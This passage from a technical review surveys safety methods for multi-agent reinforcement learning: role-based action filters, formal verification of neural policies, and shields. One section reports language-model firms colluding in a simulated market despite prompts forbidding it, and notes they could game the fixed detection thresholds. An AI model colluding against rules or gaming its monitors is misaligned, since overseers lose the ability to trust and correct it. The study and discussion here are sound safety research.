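### Zero violations in four environments

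Soulé and colleagues tested the framework in four simulated environments. In the first, predators hunt prey together. In the second, based on the game Overcooked, a chef, an assistant and a server prepare meals. In the third, agents work in a warehouse in roles such as transporter and inventory manager, and in the fourth, they defend a computer network under attack. For each environment, the researchers picked the training algorithm that earned the highest reward without an organisation, then used it to train a team with roles at hardness 1.

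| Environment | Rule violations | Organisational fit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 12.3% → 0% | 0.43 → 0.87 | 200.1 → 245.8 |
| Kitchen | 7.1% → 0% | 0.48 → 0.91 | 348.2 → 391.2 |
| Warehouse | 7.8% → 0% | 0.50 → 0.90 | 257.4 → 307.1 |
| Network defence | 12.2% → 0% | 0.45 → 0.83 | 162.4 → 188.9 |

Rewards rose by 12% to 23%, and they also varied less from run to run.

The zero violation rates follow from the set-up, because at hardness 1 the software removes every forbidden action before the agent chooses. A violation could only come from a bug in the filter. The comparison teams had no organisation, so their rates of 7% to 12% measure how often agents break rules that played no part in their training.

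The results at hardness 0 give no evidence that penalties alone teach agents to obey the rules. The kitchen agents broke the rules at a rate of 7.1% and the warehouse agents at 7.8%, exactly the same rates as the teams without an organisation. Either the penalties had no effect or these are the same runs with a different label.

The guarantee also depends on keeping the filter in place after training. An agent trained behind a filter never experiences the consequences of forbidden actions, so it has no reason to learn to avoid them. A developer who deployed the networks without the filter could not rely on the zeros in the table.

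The fit scores have a similar weakness, because they measure regularity in behaviour that the filters and bonuses had already made more regular. They also don't measure safety. If two robots collided in the same way in every run, TEMM would find long shared sequences, and the robots should get a good score for their roles.

The experiment is a useful test of TEMM itself, though, because the designers had imposed the roles and goals and knew what TEMM should find. Consistency between the imposed and inferred organisations ranged from 0.76 for network defence to 0.89 for the kitchen. Recovering roles from filtered behaviour is presumably easier than finding them in a team that trained freely.

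Soulé and colleagues also trained teams with roles but without explicit goals, and this comparison helps to explain the higher rewards.

| Environment | No organisation | Roles only | Roles and goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 200.1 | 208.4 | 245.8 |
| Kitchen | 348.2 | 348.9 | 391.2 |
| Warehouse | 257.4 | 278.6 | 307.1 |

Roles alone account for less than half of the improvement in the warehouse and almost none of it in the kitchen. Most of the gain came with the goal bonuses, which give agents intermediate rewards. If the reported rewards include those bonuses, some of the gain is the bonuses themselves rather than better performance.

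### Obedience, sufficiency and feasibility

A safety argument based on roles needs three claims. Here, $F_i(h_i)$ is the set of actions that agent $i$'s role permits after history $h_i$, and $\Phi$ is the team's safety requirement.

| Claim | What it requires | How it can fail at the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Every agent always picks an action in $F_i(h_i)$ | Someone switches the filter off |
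| Sufficiency | If every agent obeys, the team satisfies $\Phi$ | Each robot may enter an empty doorway, so both enter at once |
| Feasibility | $F_i(h_i)$ is never empty, and the agents can fulfil their duties together | A robot in the doorway may not stop there, may not reverse and may not approach the robot ahead |

Soulé and colleagues tested only whether agents follow their roles. Their violation rate counts departures from those roles, so it would stay at zero even if following them caused two agents to collide.

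Sufficiency means that the roles together imply the system-level requirement, just as the individual requirements must in agent-by-agent checks. A role rule can use only its own agent's history and observations. If a robot's camera cannot show that the other robot is about to enter, a rule based on that camera cannot distinguish the dangerous case from the harmless one. The designers then have to forbid entering in both cases or coordinate the two roles, for example by giving robot 1 priority.

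Filters make sufficiency much easier to prove, because a verifier can ignore the networks and assume that each agent may pick any permitted action at any time. If no combination of permitted actions leads to a collision in the model of the room, then no policy restricted by the filters can cause one in that model, however badly it was trained. The number of joint states can still be enormous, but the verifier doesn't have to analyse millions of weights. Contracts between agents, covered later with other runtime methods, are one way to prove that duties suffice together.

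Even in a small specification, it is easy to overlook whether all the rules can be satisfied together. In the soccer example, every agent in the middle role is obliged to commit to $m_2$, but exactly one agent may do so. A team with a left and a right middle therefore cannot satisfy the specification as written. Hübner and colleagues presumably meant the obligation to lapse once an agent has committed to the mission. A human player would understand that, but a program that enforced the rules literally would always find either a player who had not met the obligation or too many players on the mission.

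Impossible duties can also make sufficiency misleading. If no run satisfies all the roles, the statement "whenever every agent obeys, the team is safe" is trivially true because the agents can never all obey. A verifier could prove it, but the proof wouldn't show whether the running team is safe. Even when every agent always has a permitted action, the team may make no progress, as when two agents that must yield each wait for the other.

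Soulé and colleagues acknowledge a potential bias related to feasibility, because they designed the rules to cover every observation. That is sensible in a simulator, where the designers know the observations. On a real robot, someone has to decide what the filter does when no rule applies. Allowing every action removes the protection, but the robot can get stuck in the doorway if the filter allows none.

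### Later work by the same group

*Streamlining Resilient Kubernetes Autoscaling with Multi-Agent Systems* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to Kubernetes, software that runs many copies of online services on a cluster of computers. The agents add or remove copies to cope with crashes, bottlenecks and attacks. They train against a simulated attacker in a simulation based on records from the real cluster, which they then control. They outperformed three existing systems on a measure of resilience, a weighted sum of five quantities, including latency and the share of available entry points. A good value for one quantity can therefore make up for a bad value for another. Roles and missions are optional in this framework, and the researchers validate the trained behaviour by empirical analysis.

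*Assisting Multi-Agent System Design with MOISE+ and MARL* turns the procedure into a general design method with four steps: model the environment, train under organisational constraints, analyse the behaviour and transfer the policies. It reports that the resulting teams performed as expected and complied with the design requirements. Soulé's doctoral thesis applies a similar method to a drone swarm, a company network and a set of online services. The thesis found better resilience, adaptability and autonomy than with centralised approaches, according to the summary in LCIS's *PhD Defence "On the Organisation of a Multi-Agent Cyberdefense System"* (2025). These results make the approach look more practical, but they only measure performance and compliance. Establishing sufficiency would require a proof.

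### Published rules with sanctions

Roles are also common in teams of language-model agents. *Agentic University* (2026) places MOISE+ in the same line of work as MetaGPT, which organises agents' work through standard operating procedures, and ChatDev, which assigns specialised roles to the stages of software development. A role that exists only as text in a prompt does not block the agent from acting outside it. Enforcing the role takes another mechanism, such as sanctions or a message protocol that a verifier has checked.

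Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written rule with a rule backed by sanctions. In their simulated market, two firms run by language models repeatedly decide how much of each of two goods to produce. The more they produce of a good, the lower its price. The firms cannot talk to each other, but each can see past quantities and prices. They can collude by dividing the market, so that each firm makes mostly one good and faces little competition for it.

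The experiment compared firms with no rules, firms whose prompts prohibited collusion, and firms under a published set of rules with sanctions. Each published rule specifies whom it applies to, what they must do, when it applies, and what happens if they don't comply. The obligations in the original MOISE+ lack that last part. A conventional program looks for signs of collusion in the public market data. Another applies the sanctions, which start with a warning, rise to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and end in suspension. Firms can return to good standing by improving their behaviour. Apart from suspension, which forces production to zero, the system does not change the firms' decisions.

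The argument for sanctions assumes only that firms want profit. If collusion earns an extra $\Delta\pi$ per round, enforcement follows with probability $p$, and the resulting loss is $S$, collusion doesn't pay when

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi.$$

In the earlier market experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, the price of a good is $100 - Q/2$, where $Q$ is the total quantity, and each firm makes one good at a cost of 40 per unit and the other at 50. A firm earns about 1,444 per round in the competitive equilibrium and 1,800 if the firms divide the market so that each sells only the good it makes at lower cost, so $\Delta\pi$ is about 356. A 35% fine on 1,800 would be 630, which would deter collusion on its own if colluding firms were fined with a probability of at least 56%. With a 100% fine, a probability of 20% would be enough.

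Each condition had 90 runs, using three language models in six pairings. The runs were sorted into five tiers, from no evidence of collusion (0) to severe collusion (4).

| Outcome | No rules | Written prohibition | Rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Sanctions reduced the average tier in all six pairings, while the prohibition had a small and inconsistent effect. When both firms used GPT-5 Mini, collusion was higher with the prohibition, with the average tier rising from 2.93 to 3.60. This is good evidence that telling these models not to collude wasn't enough. But all three were small, fast models from 2025, and stronger ones may respond differently to written rules. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 kept to its instructions even after seeing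 a teammate's cheat get accepted.

Sanctions did not produce strict obedience. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times, with at least one of these sanctions in 81 of the 90 runs. The first sanction took effect around round five on average. That delay is tolerable when the harm is a few rounds of high prices, but a sanction that arrives after the harm is too late to prevent a collision.

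The measurement also has the same problem as the organisational fit score. Two of the detector's four signals are the concentration of production in one firm and the specialisation of each firm in one good, and the collusion tiers come from the same two quantities. The sanctions therefore pushed firms to improve on the measures the researchers used to judge success. Two firms could keep prices high while looking competitive on those measures if each held back production of both goods. Total profit fell by 16%, which suggests that collusion became less lucrative, but some of that drop came from the fines themselves. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds.

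The paper proposes model checking the rules as future work. A firm can be in only five states under the rules, so some properties should be easy to check, such as whether a suspended firm can always return to good standing. That would be a proof about the rules alone, and proving that the market stays competitive would also require a model of how language-model firms respond to them.

### What rules from above can lose

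Designers who impose roles may forbid good solutions they didn't think of. Trained robots might learn to go through the doorway with the second starting just before the first has cleared it. A rule against advancing while another robot is near the opening would forbid this, even if it were safe at the speeds involved. Soulé and colleagues acknowledge that predefined organisations may adapt poorly to surroundings where roles are unclear or change over time.

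The higher rewards in their experiments don't refute this objection. If $\Pi$ is the set of all joint policies, $\Pi_F$ the set that the filters allow, and $V$ the expected reward from the original task, then

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_F} V(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi),$$

because removing options can't improve the best one. Filters can raise rewards only by helping an imperfect training method find a good policy, for instance because it has fewer policies to search. As training methods improve, that benefit should shrink, while the cost of any good policies that the rules exclude remains.

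One reply is that designers don't have to specify everything. *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) notes that Hannoun and colleagues' original MOISE, the predecessor of MOISE+, lets designers specify the agents' social behaviour fully or only partly. They could forbid the joint actions that lead to collisions and leave everything else, including who goes first, to training. *MOS-2* (2015) describes how agents in MOISE can also switch roles or create obligations during operation, but only according to logic fixed at design time. Each of these freedoms gives the verifier more cases to cover.

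I find another reply more convincing, that developers can let training find the convention and then turn it into a rule. They could train the robots freely, use a method such as TEMM to discover that robot 2 usually waits, record this as robot 2's role, and check that the resulting roles are sufficient and feasible. They would then install the role as a filter at full hardness. Soulé and colleagues plan to explore using language models to generate specifications from observed behaviour, which could automate part of this.

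Such a procedure would avoid the main difficulty with the drones' decision trees, which disagreed with the networks too often for a proof about the trees to apply to the networks. When a filter imposes the rule, it blocks the networks' departures from it, so they no longer threaten safety. An inaccurate description of what the robots learned would then slow the robots at the doorway, but it could not cause a collision that the rules exclude.

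## How can the neural policies themselves be checked before deployment?

A filter makes a proof easier because the verifier can ignore the networks, but someone first has to write rules for every agent. Without such rules, the verifier has to analyse the trained networks together with a model of how the world responds to them. This is difficult because the networks might act in so many situations, even though their weights are fixed and known after training.

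### Bound propagation

The cheapest way to cover many situations at once is to feed a network ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose two robots are 1 metre apart and drive straight towards each other. Each moves at a speed of

$$v = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

metres per second, where $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The input $x_1$ is the robot's speed allowance, between 0.4 and 0.6, and $x_2$ is a reduction for slippery floors, between 0.1 and 0.2. A real policy chains together many such units, but one is enough to show the method.

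The difference is at least $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$ and at most $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$, so each speed lies in $[0.2, 0.5]$. After one second, the gap between the robots lies in

$$1 - [0.2,\,0.5] - [0.2,\,0.5] = [0,\,0.6].$$

If the specification demands a margin of 0.1 metres, these bounds can't confirm it. Whether the robots can really get that close depends on something the ranges leave out. If the robots' inputs vary independently, both speeds can reach 0.5 at once and the gap can shrink to 0. But suppose a scheduler splits a total allowance of 1 between the robots, so that $x_1 + x_1' = 1$, with primes for the second robot. Then the gap is

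$$1 - (x_1 - x_2) - (x_1' - x_2') = x_2 + x_2',$$

which lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The margin always holds, but the ranges still fail to prove it, because they combine the highest allowance of one robot with the highest allowance of the other.

Linear bound propagation carries formulas forward instead of ranges. Here $x_1 - x_2$ is never negative, so the ReLU changes nothing and the method can use $v = x_1 - x_2$, which lets the allowances cancel. When $z$ can have either sign, the method encloses the ReLU between straight lines. For $z$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the upper line is

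$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

If the floor reduction could reach 0.5, $z$ would range from −0.1 to 0.5. At $z = 0$, the line would then allow a speed of 0.083, although the robot is standing still.

Ignoring how quantities are related loosens the bounds much more over many steps than over one. Suppose a robot is up to 0.1 metres off its line and its controller corrects half of the error at each step. After ten steps the error is at most 0.1 millimetres. But a method that treats the error and the correction as unrelated ranges has to allow for corrections in the wrong direction, so its bound grows by half at each step and reaches 5.8 metres after ten.

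Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, preserve such connections by unrolling the whole run into one graph, with a copy of the network and of the robot's motion for each step. They also enclose nonlinear motion between linear bounds, so that linear formulas can pass through the entire graph. If the result is too loose, their algorithm uses branch and bound, which splits the problem at a ReLU or at a value of the state and bounds each part separately. They report significant improvements over earlier tools, but call scalability the central obstacle, because current solvers can't handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion found in real autonomous systems. Their method is for a single controller.

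### Exact encodings and why they are hard

An exact encoding describes the network without any looseness. For each ReLU that could be on or off, it adds a switch $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1. With $z$ between −0.1 and 0.5, the constraints are

$$v \ge 0, \qquad v \ge z, \qquad v \le 0.5\,\delta, \qquad v \le z + 0.1\,(1-\delta).$$

Setting $\delta = 0$ forces $v = 0$, and setting $\delta = 1$ forces $v = z$. The verifier adds constraints for the world and for the opposite of the specification, such as "the gap is below 0.1", then uses a solver to search for a solution. Any solution is a concrete counterexample. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the specification holds. This formulation is a mixed-integer linear program. Other tools use logical constraints similarly.

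The number of switch settings doubles with every undecided ReLU. If two robots each have 40 undecided ReLUs, a single step has $2^{80}$ possible settings, about $10^{24}$, and ten steps involve 800 switches. Solvers rule out most settings without trying them, but no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Marzari and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-hard even for one decision by one network. It is NP-hard because ReLUs can act as logic gates. For inputs of 0 or 1, $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ equals 1 only if $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and $1 - a$ reverses an input. A network can therefore evaluate any logical formula, so a fast general verifier could determine whether the formula can ever be true, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

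When Marzari and colleagues compared tools on single decisions, bound propagation consistently beat exact solvers as the number of properties to check grew. Exact solvers are more useful for debugging because they return a specific input on which the policy fails. Many tools first use bound propagation to find ReLUs that are always on or always off, as in the robot example, so that the exact solver needs switches only for the rest.

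### Agents with memory

Hosseini and colleagues apply this combination to teams whose networks have memory. At each step, agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$ of the world and combines it with its memory $h_i$ to produce an action and a new memory. The verifier tracks the state of the world and all the agents' memories together. Each agent sees only its own observation, so the model fits settings where walls block a robot's view.

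Hosseini and colleagues prove that verification over runs of unlimited length is undecidable even with one agent. Their proof uses a world that copies the agent's last action into its next state. Recurrent networks, which have memory, can simulate any computer program if their numbers have unlimited precision. A verifier that could always decide whether such an agent's output will ever exceed some threshold could therefore also decide whether any program will ever stop, which is impossible. A deployed network with 32 memory cells of 32 bits each has $2^{1024}$ possible memory states, so the question is decidable in principle for a finite world, but there are far too many states to list.

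Because the problem is undecidable, no method can give an answer in every case, though some can in certain cases. Hosseini and colleagues use three such methods, each of which checks a limited number of steps.

| Property | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | An inductive invariant with no unsafe states | An unsafe state within the limit |
| Eventually reaches the goal | Every run reaches it within the limit | A loop that avoids the goal, or an invariant without goal states |

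To find an invariant, the verifier can start with the initial states and keep adding successors until nothing new appears. It can also start with every conceivable state and work out where the team could be after one step, two steps and so on, until all the remaining states are safe. If neither search succeeds within the limit, the verifier returns "unknown".

The loop search, as printed, contains a mistake. It reports a loop if some state is reachable at two different steps, even if no single run visits it twice. Consider a counter that starts at 0 or 1 and goes up by one at each step. The value 1 is reachable at steps 0 and 1, so the printed procedure would wrongly report that some run never reaches 10. In fact, no run returns to 1, and every run reaches 10. Requiring both visits to belong to the same run fixes the problem. An integer program can easily include that requirement, and the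 software may already do so.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the methods mostly on single agents. In one task, the agent pushes a cart to balance a pole on it. For a network with two layers of 16 memory cells, they proved in 5 to 12 seconds per limit that the pole stays within each of four angle limits forever. For a network with one layer of 32 cells, they proved the tightest limit in 41 seconds, but the tool timed out after 10,000 seconds on two of the looser limits. A pole that stays within the tightest limit also stays within the looser ones, so the timeouts are not evidence against the policy. The proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart and pole, and extending them to the original simulator would require a bound on the approximation error.

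Another task was to land a spacecraft in wind. Checking its angle ten steps ahead took 6.6 to 9.2 minutes, compared with 23 to 37 minutes for the exact encoding alone. That is about four times faster, though the paper describes the speed-up at longer horizons as around an order of magnitude. Bound propagation alone settled only some properties up to three steps ahead.

The only test with a team used two or four agents that were supposed to spread out over landmarks, and covered horizons of up to nine steps. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The test checked only whether the first agent keeps reaching a landmark and whether it reaches one and stays there. According to the paper's text, the first property held and the second failed. (The printed formulas swap the properties' names, which would make the result impossible, because an agent that stays at a landmark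 also keeps reaching it.) The test did not check whether the agents avoided collisions, which they were also supposed to do.

### Working backwards from a collision

*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) addresses collisions directly. Most verifiers compute forwards from the agents' starting positions to find where they could end up. This works badly for agents that have learned to avoid each other. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a convex set containing both routes also contains the obstacle between them, so the verifier reports a possible collision that never occurs.

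Dong and colleagues instead start from the collision and ask which situations could lead to one in the next step. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of relative positions at which two agents collide, and $\bar{\mathcal{P}}$ a set that contains every relative position from which their networks could bring them into $\mathcal{C}$ one step later. If

$$\bar{\mathcal{P}} \subseteq \mathcal{C},$$

only agents that are already colliding can collide in the next step. Agents that start apart therefore never collide, however long they run. This is an inductive invariant, with "not colliding" as the invariant set.

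They use relative positions because the other agent moves. Two agents could collide almost anywhere on the floor, so a set of dangerous absolute positions would cover nearly all of it. To compute $\bar{\mathcal{P}}$, they pick several directions and solve one integer program for each to find how far the dangerous relative positions extend in that direction. The resulting polygon contains every dangerous relative position, but may also include some safe ones.

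A robot avoiding one neighbour may back into another, and checking the agents in pairs can also rule this out. Each agent's network receives the positions of the whole team, so the solver analyses each pair with all the other agents allowed to be anywhere. A proof for that pair then covers every way the others could influence it, and if all pairs pass, the team is safe.

In the main experiment, two networks had learned to imitate an established collision-avoidance algorithm with a mean squared error of only 0.001, but the pair still failed the test. When agent 2 was to the lower right of agent 1, their paths to their goals crossed and a collision was possible. Even after a failed test, the polygon can be used during operation. A small linear program without any neural networks can check whether the agents' estimated positions overlap with it, and if they don't, no collision can occur in the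 next step. The offline calculation took 11 seconds and the online check 1.4 milliseconds. Further polygons, each computed from the previous one, extended the analysis to five steps.

They also ran the method on teams of up to ten agents, which took 200 to 320 seconds of offline computation per pair. Checking all 45 pairs in a team of ten would take up to about four hours in sequence, or a little over five minutes in parallel. These agents had not learned to avoid each other, so the experiment shows how long the method takes but does not prove that a team of ten is safe. The example that did pass the offline check had one moving agent and one stationary agent.

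The method assumes that the agents move according to known linear equations, have no memory, and all observe the whole team with bounded errors. The last assumption excludes the doorway robots. Dong and colleagues list agents with separate observations and more general motion as future work. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) has since extended backward analysis to nonlinear motion, for a single controller. It computes a set containing every state that might lead to a collision, which may be too large, and a set containing only states that are certain to lead to a goal, which may be too small. It also combines backward with forward analysis, which improved performance on the paper's benchmarks.

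### How much of an agent's memory is dangerous?

A robot with memory may be safe at the doorway after most histories and unsafe after a few. Marzari and Marchesini fix a situation and its observation, then estimate what share of the agent's feasible memories would make it choose an undesired action. A memory is feasible if the agent can actually have it in that situation.

Calculating the exact share of cases in which a policy goes wrong is #P-hard, because it requires counting the bad cases, which is generally harder than the NP-hard problem of deciding whether one exists. Marzari and Marchesini therefore estimate the share by sampling. During training, they record which memories occur in which situations and train a classifier to recognise feasible ones. They then generate random memories, keep those the classifier accepts, and count how often the policy goes wrong.

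The same classical bound used for simulated runs gives the number of accepted memories they need. In their example, the estimate should be within 5 percentage points of the true value with 99.9% confidence. They allot 1 point of that margin to the classifier's measured error, 2 points to uncertainty about that error and 2 points to sampling error. If the allowed 0.1% chance of exceeding the margin is split evenly between the last two, they need about 10,400 test cases for the classifier and the same number of accepted memories.

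In a navigation task on a 4 × 4 grid, the classifier made the estimated violation rate much more accurate. An exact calculation over feasible memories gave a rate of 1.44%, while random memories gave 23.9% without the classifier and 1.42% with it. The estimate with the classifier took 0.03 seconds, compared with almost four minutes for the exact calculation. On an 8 × 8 grid, about 13% of feasible memories led to violations, although the policies had performed well in training.

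The team experiments had two agents that must both push a box when they stand in front of it.

| Grid | Estimated violation rate | Stated margin at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1.18% | ±1.76 points |
| 20 × 20 | 1.73% | ±2.12 points |

Both margins are larger than the estimates, so the results are compatible with no violations. They are more useful as upper limits of about 2.9% and 3.9%. Each figure is for the worse of the two agents, since the method checks each agent separately.

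Even those limits may be too optimistic, because the theorem adds the classifier's overall error rate to an estimate that uses only accepted memories. On a 16 × 16 navigation grid, the classifier was wrong on 1.64% of its test cases and accepted about 12.7% of the candidates. If the test cases resembled the candidates and all of the errors were false acceptances, about 13% of the accepted memories would be infeasible, which exceeds the stated margin of 2.61 percentage points.

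The share also isn't the probability of an accident, because it gives equal weight to equal volumes of memory. A memory that occurs once in a million runs can count as much as one that occurs in every run. The method takes a lot of computation for rare failures, as Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge. Shrinking the sampling margin to 0.01 percentage points at 99% confidence would take about 265 million accepted memories.

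### The Markov chain that trained policies produce

If the world has a finite number of states and known probabilities, a verifier can check the policies without analyzing the inside of the networks. Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023) do this in *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*. They start from the initial state, give each network its observation and record the joint action. They then add only the states this action can lead to, and repeat the procedure for each new state. Because the networks' outputs determine the action in every state, only chance affects what happens next, and the result is a Markov chain. A model checker can then calculate the probability of a collision for runs of any length.

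Checking only the states that the trained agents can reach can save a lot of work. In one test environment, a factory, four agents each control a machine, and two machines must not work on the same job at once. The full model has 10.3 million states and 2.04 billion transitions, and the model checker ran out of memory on it. The trained agents could reach fewer than 12,000 of those states. Building and checking the chain of reachable states took about two hours per property, mostly spent querying the networks.

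The team was far from safe. It finished all jobs with probability 58%, and two machines worked on the same job with probability 22%. Gross and colleagues weren't trying to train good agents, and these numbers illustrate well what the method can find. Because the method queries the original networks, its results apply to them directly. Farooq and Iqbal verified decision trees instead, and needed simulations to check that the results also held for the drones' networks.

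Gross and colleagues also calculated what happens when an attacker slightly alters every observation. In the factory, the probability of running out of money rose from 0.4% to 10%. In another task, three agents share forks at a dinner table and fail if two reach for the same fork or one starves. The attack raised their probability of failure from 0% to 100%. Adding a second network meant to remove the attacker's noise made them fail even without an attack. These results are exact for the attack tested, whereas bound propagation would cover every alteration up to a given size.

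The dinner-table task scaled to 18 agents, but with 19 the model became too large for the software to read. Each agent has only two actions, but with 18 agents the method has to consider $2^{18}$ joint actions in every state, more than 260,000. It also assumes that agents have no memory and that their observations together reveal everything relevant about the state. One could in principle add the agents' memories to the state, but two runs that lead to the same positions usually leave different memories. The verifier would then have to treat them as separate states, and the chain would grow much faster. Each result also holds only for one initial state, although a designer can build a random start into the model.

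### Matching a method to a team

The table compares the methods as their developers tested them.

| Method | Horizon | Agents | Assumptions about the world | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds with branch and bound | Fixed number of steps | 1 | Known motion, possibly nonlinear, with bounded disturbances | Proof, counterexample or "unknown" |
| Temporal logic for agents with memory | Unlimited for one agent, up to 9 steps for teams | 1, 2 and 4 | Piecewise-linear, with a set of possible next states | Exact answer for bounded properties, sometimes "unknown" for unlimited ones |
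| Pairwise backward reachability | Unlimited if the offline test succeeds, otherwise up to 5 steps | 2 to 10 | Known linear motion, and every agent observes the whole team | Proof of no collision, or a possible false alarm |
| Sampling of feasible memories | One decision | 1 and 2 | Finite, with a simulator for collecting memories | Estimated share of bad memories, with a margin |
| Model checking of the induced chain | Unlimited | 3 to 18 | Finite, with known probabilities | Exact probabilities for that model |

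None of these methods can handle the doorway robots' cameras, memory and 200-step limit all at once, so developers would have to simplify the problem. If they reduced the camera image to a few numbers and removed the memory, they could put the robots on a grid and calculate the exact collision probability from the induced chain. If they kept the memory, they could use temporal logic to analyse the moments around the crossing, but this has been tested over only nine steps so far, a small part of a run.

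All five methods also require knowing the number of agents in advance, so teams of unknown size need other techniques. The five methods do not change what the agents do. Barrier functions, which can correct actions as the team runs, belong with the runtime methods.

Developers can make verification easier through their choice of policy. The two pole-balancing networks for which Hosseini and colleagues found proofs have the same total number of memory cells, but the verifier settled every limit for one within seconds and ran out of time on some limits for the other. Where training takes little compute, it could be worth training several policies and deploying one that passes verification. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) makes verification part of training, so that the controller learns to reach its goal and avoid obstacles in a way that a fast, approximate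 verifier can confirm.

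## How can a team be held to its specification while it runs?

A verifier checks policies but does not change them. If it finds a possible collision or returns "unknown", developers can retrain the robots and verify them again, or correct the robots' actions during operation. A shield corrects an agent's actions by removing or replacing unsafe ones before the agent carries them out. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) describes two designs. Pre-shielding removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses, while post-shielding checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

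A role used as an action filter works like pre-shielding, except that designers write the role's rules by hand, while software computes a shield from a specification and a model of the world. Every action the shield permits is therefore safe in that model. Developers can also use the shield during training, so that the agents don't crash while they explore.

### A shield as the solution to a game

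The software computes a shield by solving a safety game in which the team plays as a single player against its environment. The environment can do anything the model allows, and the team wins if it never enters an unsafe state.

Suppose a robot is driving towards another robot that has broken down in the doorway. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1 metre per step, and then it moves. The software starts with every combination of gap and speed, and deletes losing combinations in passes:

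- The first pass deletes every state with no gap left.
- The next deletes gaps of 1 and 2 metres at speed 3, because even a robot that brakes to speed 2 will hit the other one. It also deletes a gap of 1 metre at speed 2.
- A third pass deletes a gap of 3 metres at speed 3, because the best the robot can do is reach a gap of 1 metre at speed 2.

The state with a gap of 4 metres and a speed of 3 is never deleted, because the robot can slow to 2, 1 and 0 and stop with a metre to spare. The passes end when one deletes nothing, and the remaining states form the winning region. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in that region. It therefore makes the robot brake at 4 metres, because keeping its speed would leave it 1 metre away and unable to stop in time.

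*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended this method to teams of learning agents. A central shield checks the joint action and, if it is unsafe, substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. The shield also penalises the agents whose actions it changed. The model of the world can be coarse. In the paper's worked example, a blue and an orange agent move along a row of six cells, and the model records only the distance between them. When blue is directly to the left of orange, the specification forbids three of the nine joint actions: (stay, left), (right, left) and (right, stay), with blue's action first. The specification has no rule for the case where one empty cell separates the agents and both move into it, but solving the game rules that out because they would end up in the same cell.

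ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tested whether a larger penalty for collisions could replace the shield. With independent Q-learning, no penalty guaranteed zero collisions, and on two of the four maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets. With the central shield, there were no collisions on any map. But each map had only two agents, and the researchers could not compute a central shield for more than two.

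### From one shield to several

Their remedy was to divide the map into blocks, each with its own shield for whichever agents are inside. An agent can cross a border only if both shields allow it. In two tasks with four agents, unshielded training caused about 207 and 14,419 collisions over 20,000 episodes, and training with block shields caused none. But block shields can lower the reward. On one of the two-agent maps, the average reward was 73.9 with the central shield and 38.0 with block shields. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes such losses to agents getting stuck at borders, because neighbouring shields don't share information. Its own shields merge and split as agents meet and separate, but they check only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they don't guarantee safety indefinitely.

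These designs all need communication while the team runs. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed that need by splitting a finished central shield into one local shield per agent. Every combination of actions that the local shields permit must be safe, and each agent must be able to work out which state the shield is in without knowing what its teammates did.

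Their algorithm picks one safe joint action and then tries to add individual actions, keeping each only if all the combinations it creates are acceptable. In the earlier row of cells, suppose blue is directly to the left of orange and no wall is nearby. If the algorithm starts from (stay, stay), it can add "left" for blue and "right" for orange, but must reject the others. The agents keep four of the six safe joint actions and lose the two in which they move in the same direction. If it starts from (right, right), blue may do anything and orange must move right. Melcer and colleagues describe this kind of result as giving one agent the right of way.

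In their grid worlds, the local shields allowed an average of 22.07 joint actions per shield state, compared with 23.30 for the central shield and 25 without any shield. This average understates how much the local shields restrict agents that are close together, because agents that are far apart can do almost anything safely. Still, the locally shielded agents earned about as much reward as the centrally shielded ones on most maps, and they never collided. On one map, unshielded agents averaged 12.3 violations per 100 test episodes.

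The method assumes that all agents can compute the same description of the situation, such as their relative positions. The doorway robots can't, because each sees only its own side of the wall. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) extended the approach to agents that observe different things. The same group's *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* covers tasks with no supplied model or specification, although a shield learned from experience needs checking too.

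Even a hand-written model can be wrong. Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their models, each with subtle but serious bugs, before they had accurate ones. If a model of the row left out the end walls, for example, it would classify (right, right) as always safe, even though an orange agent already against the right-hand wall stays where it is and blue runs into it.

### Promises in a fixed order

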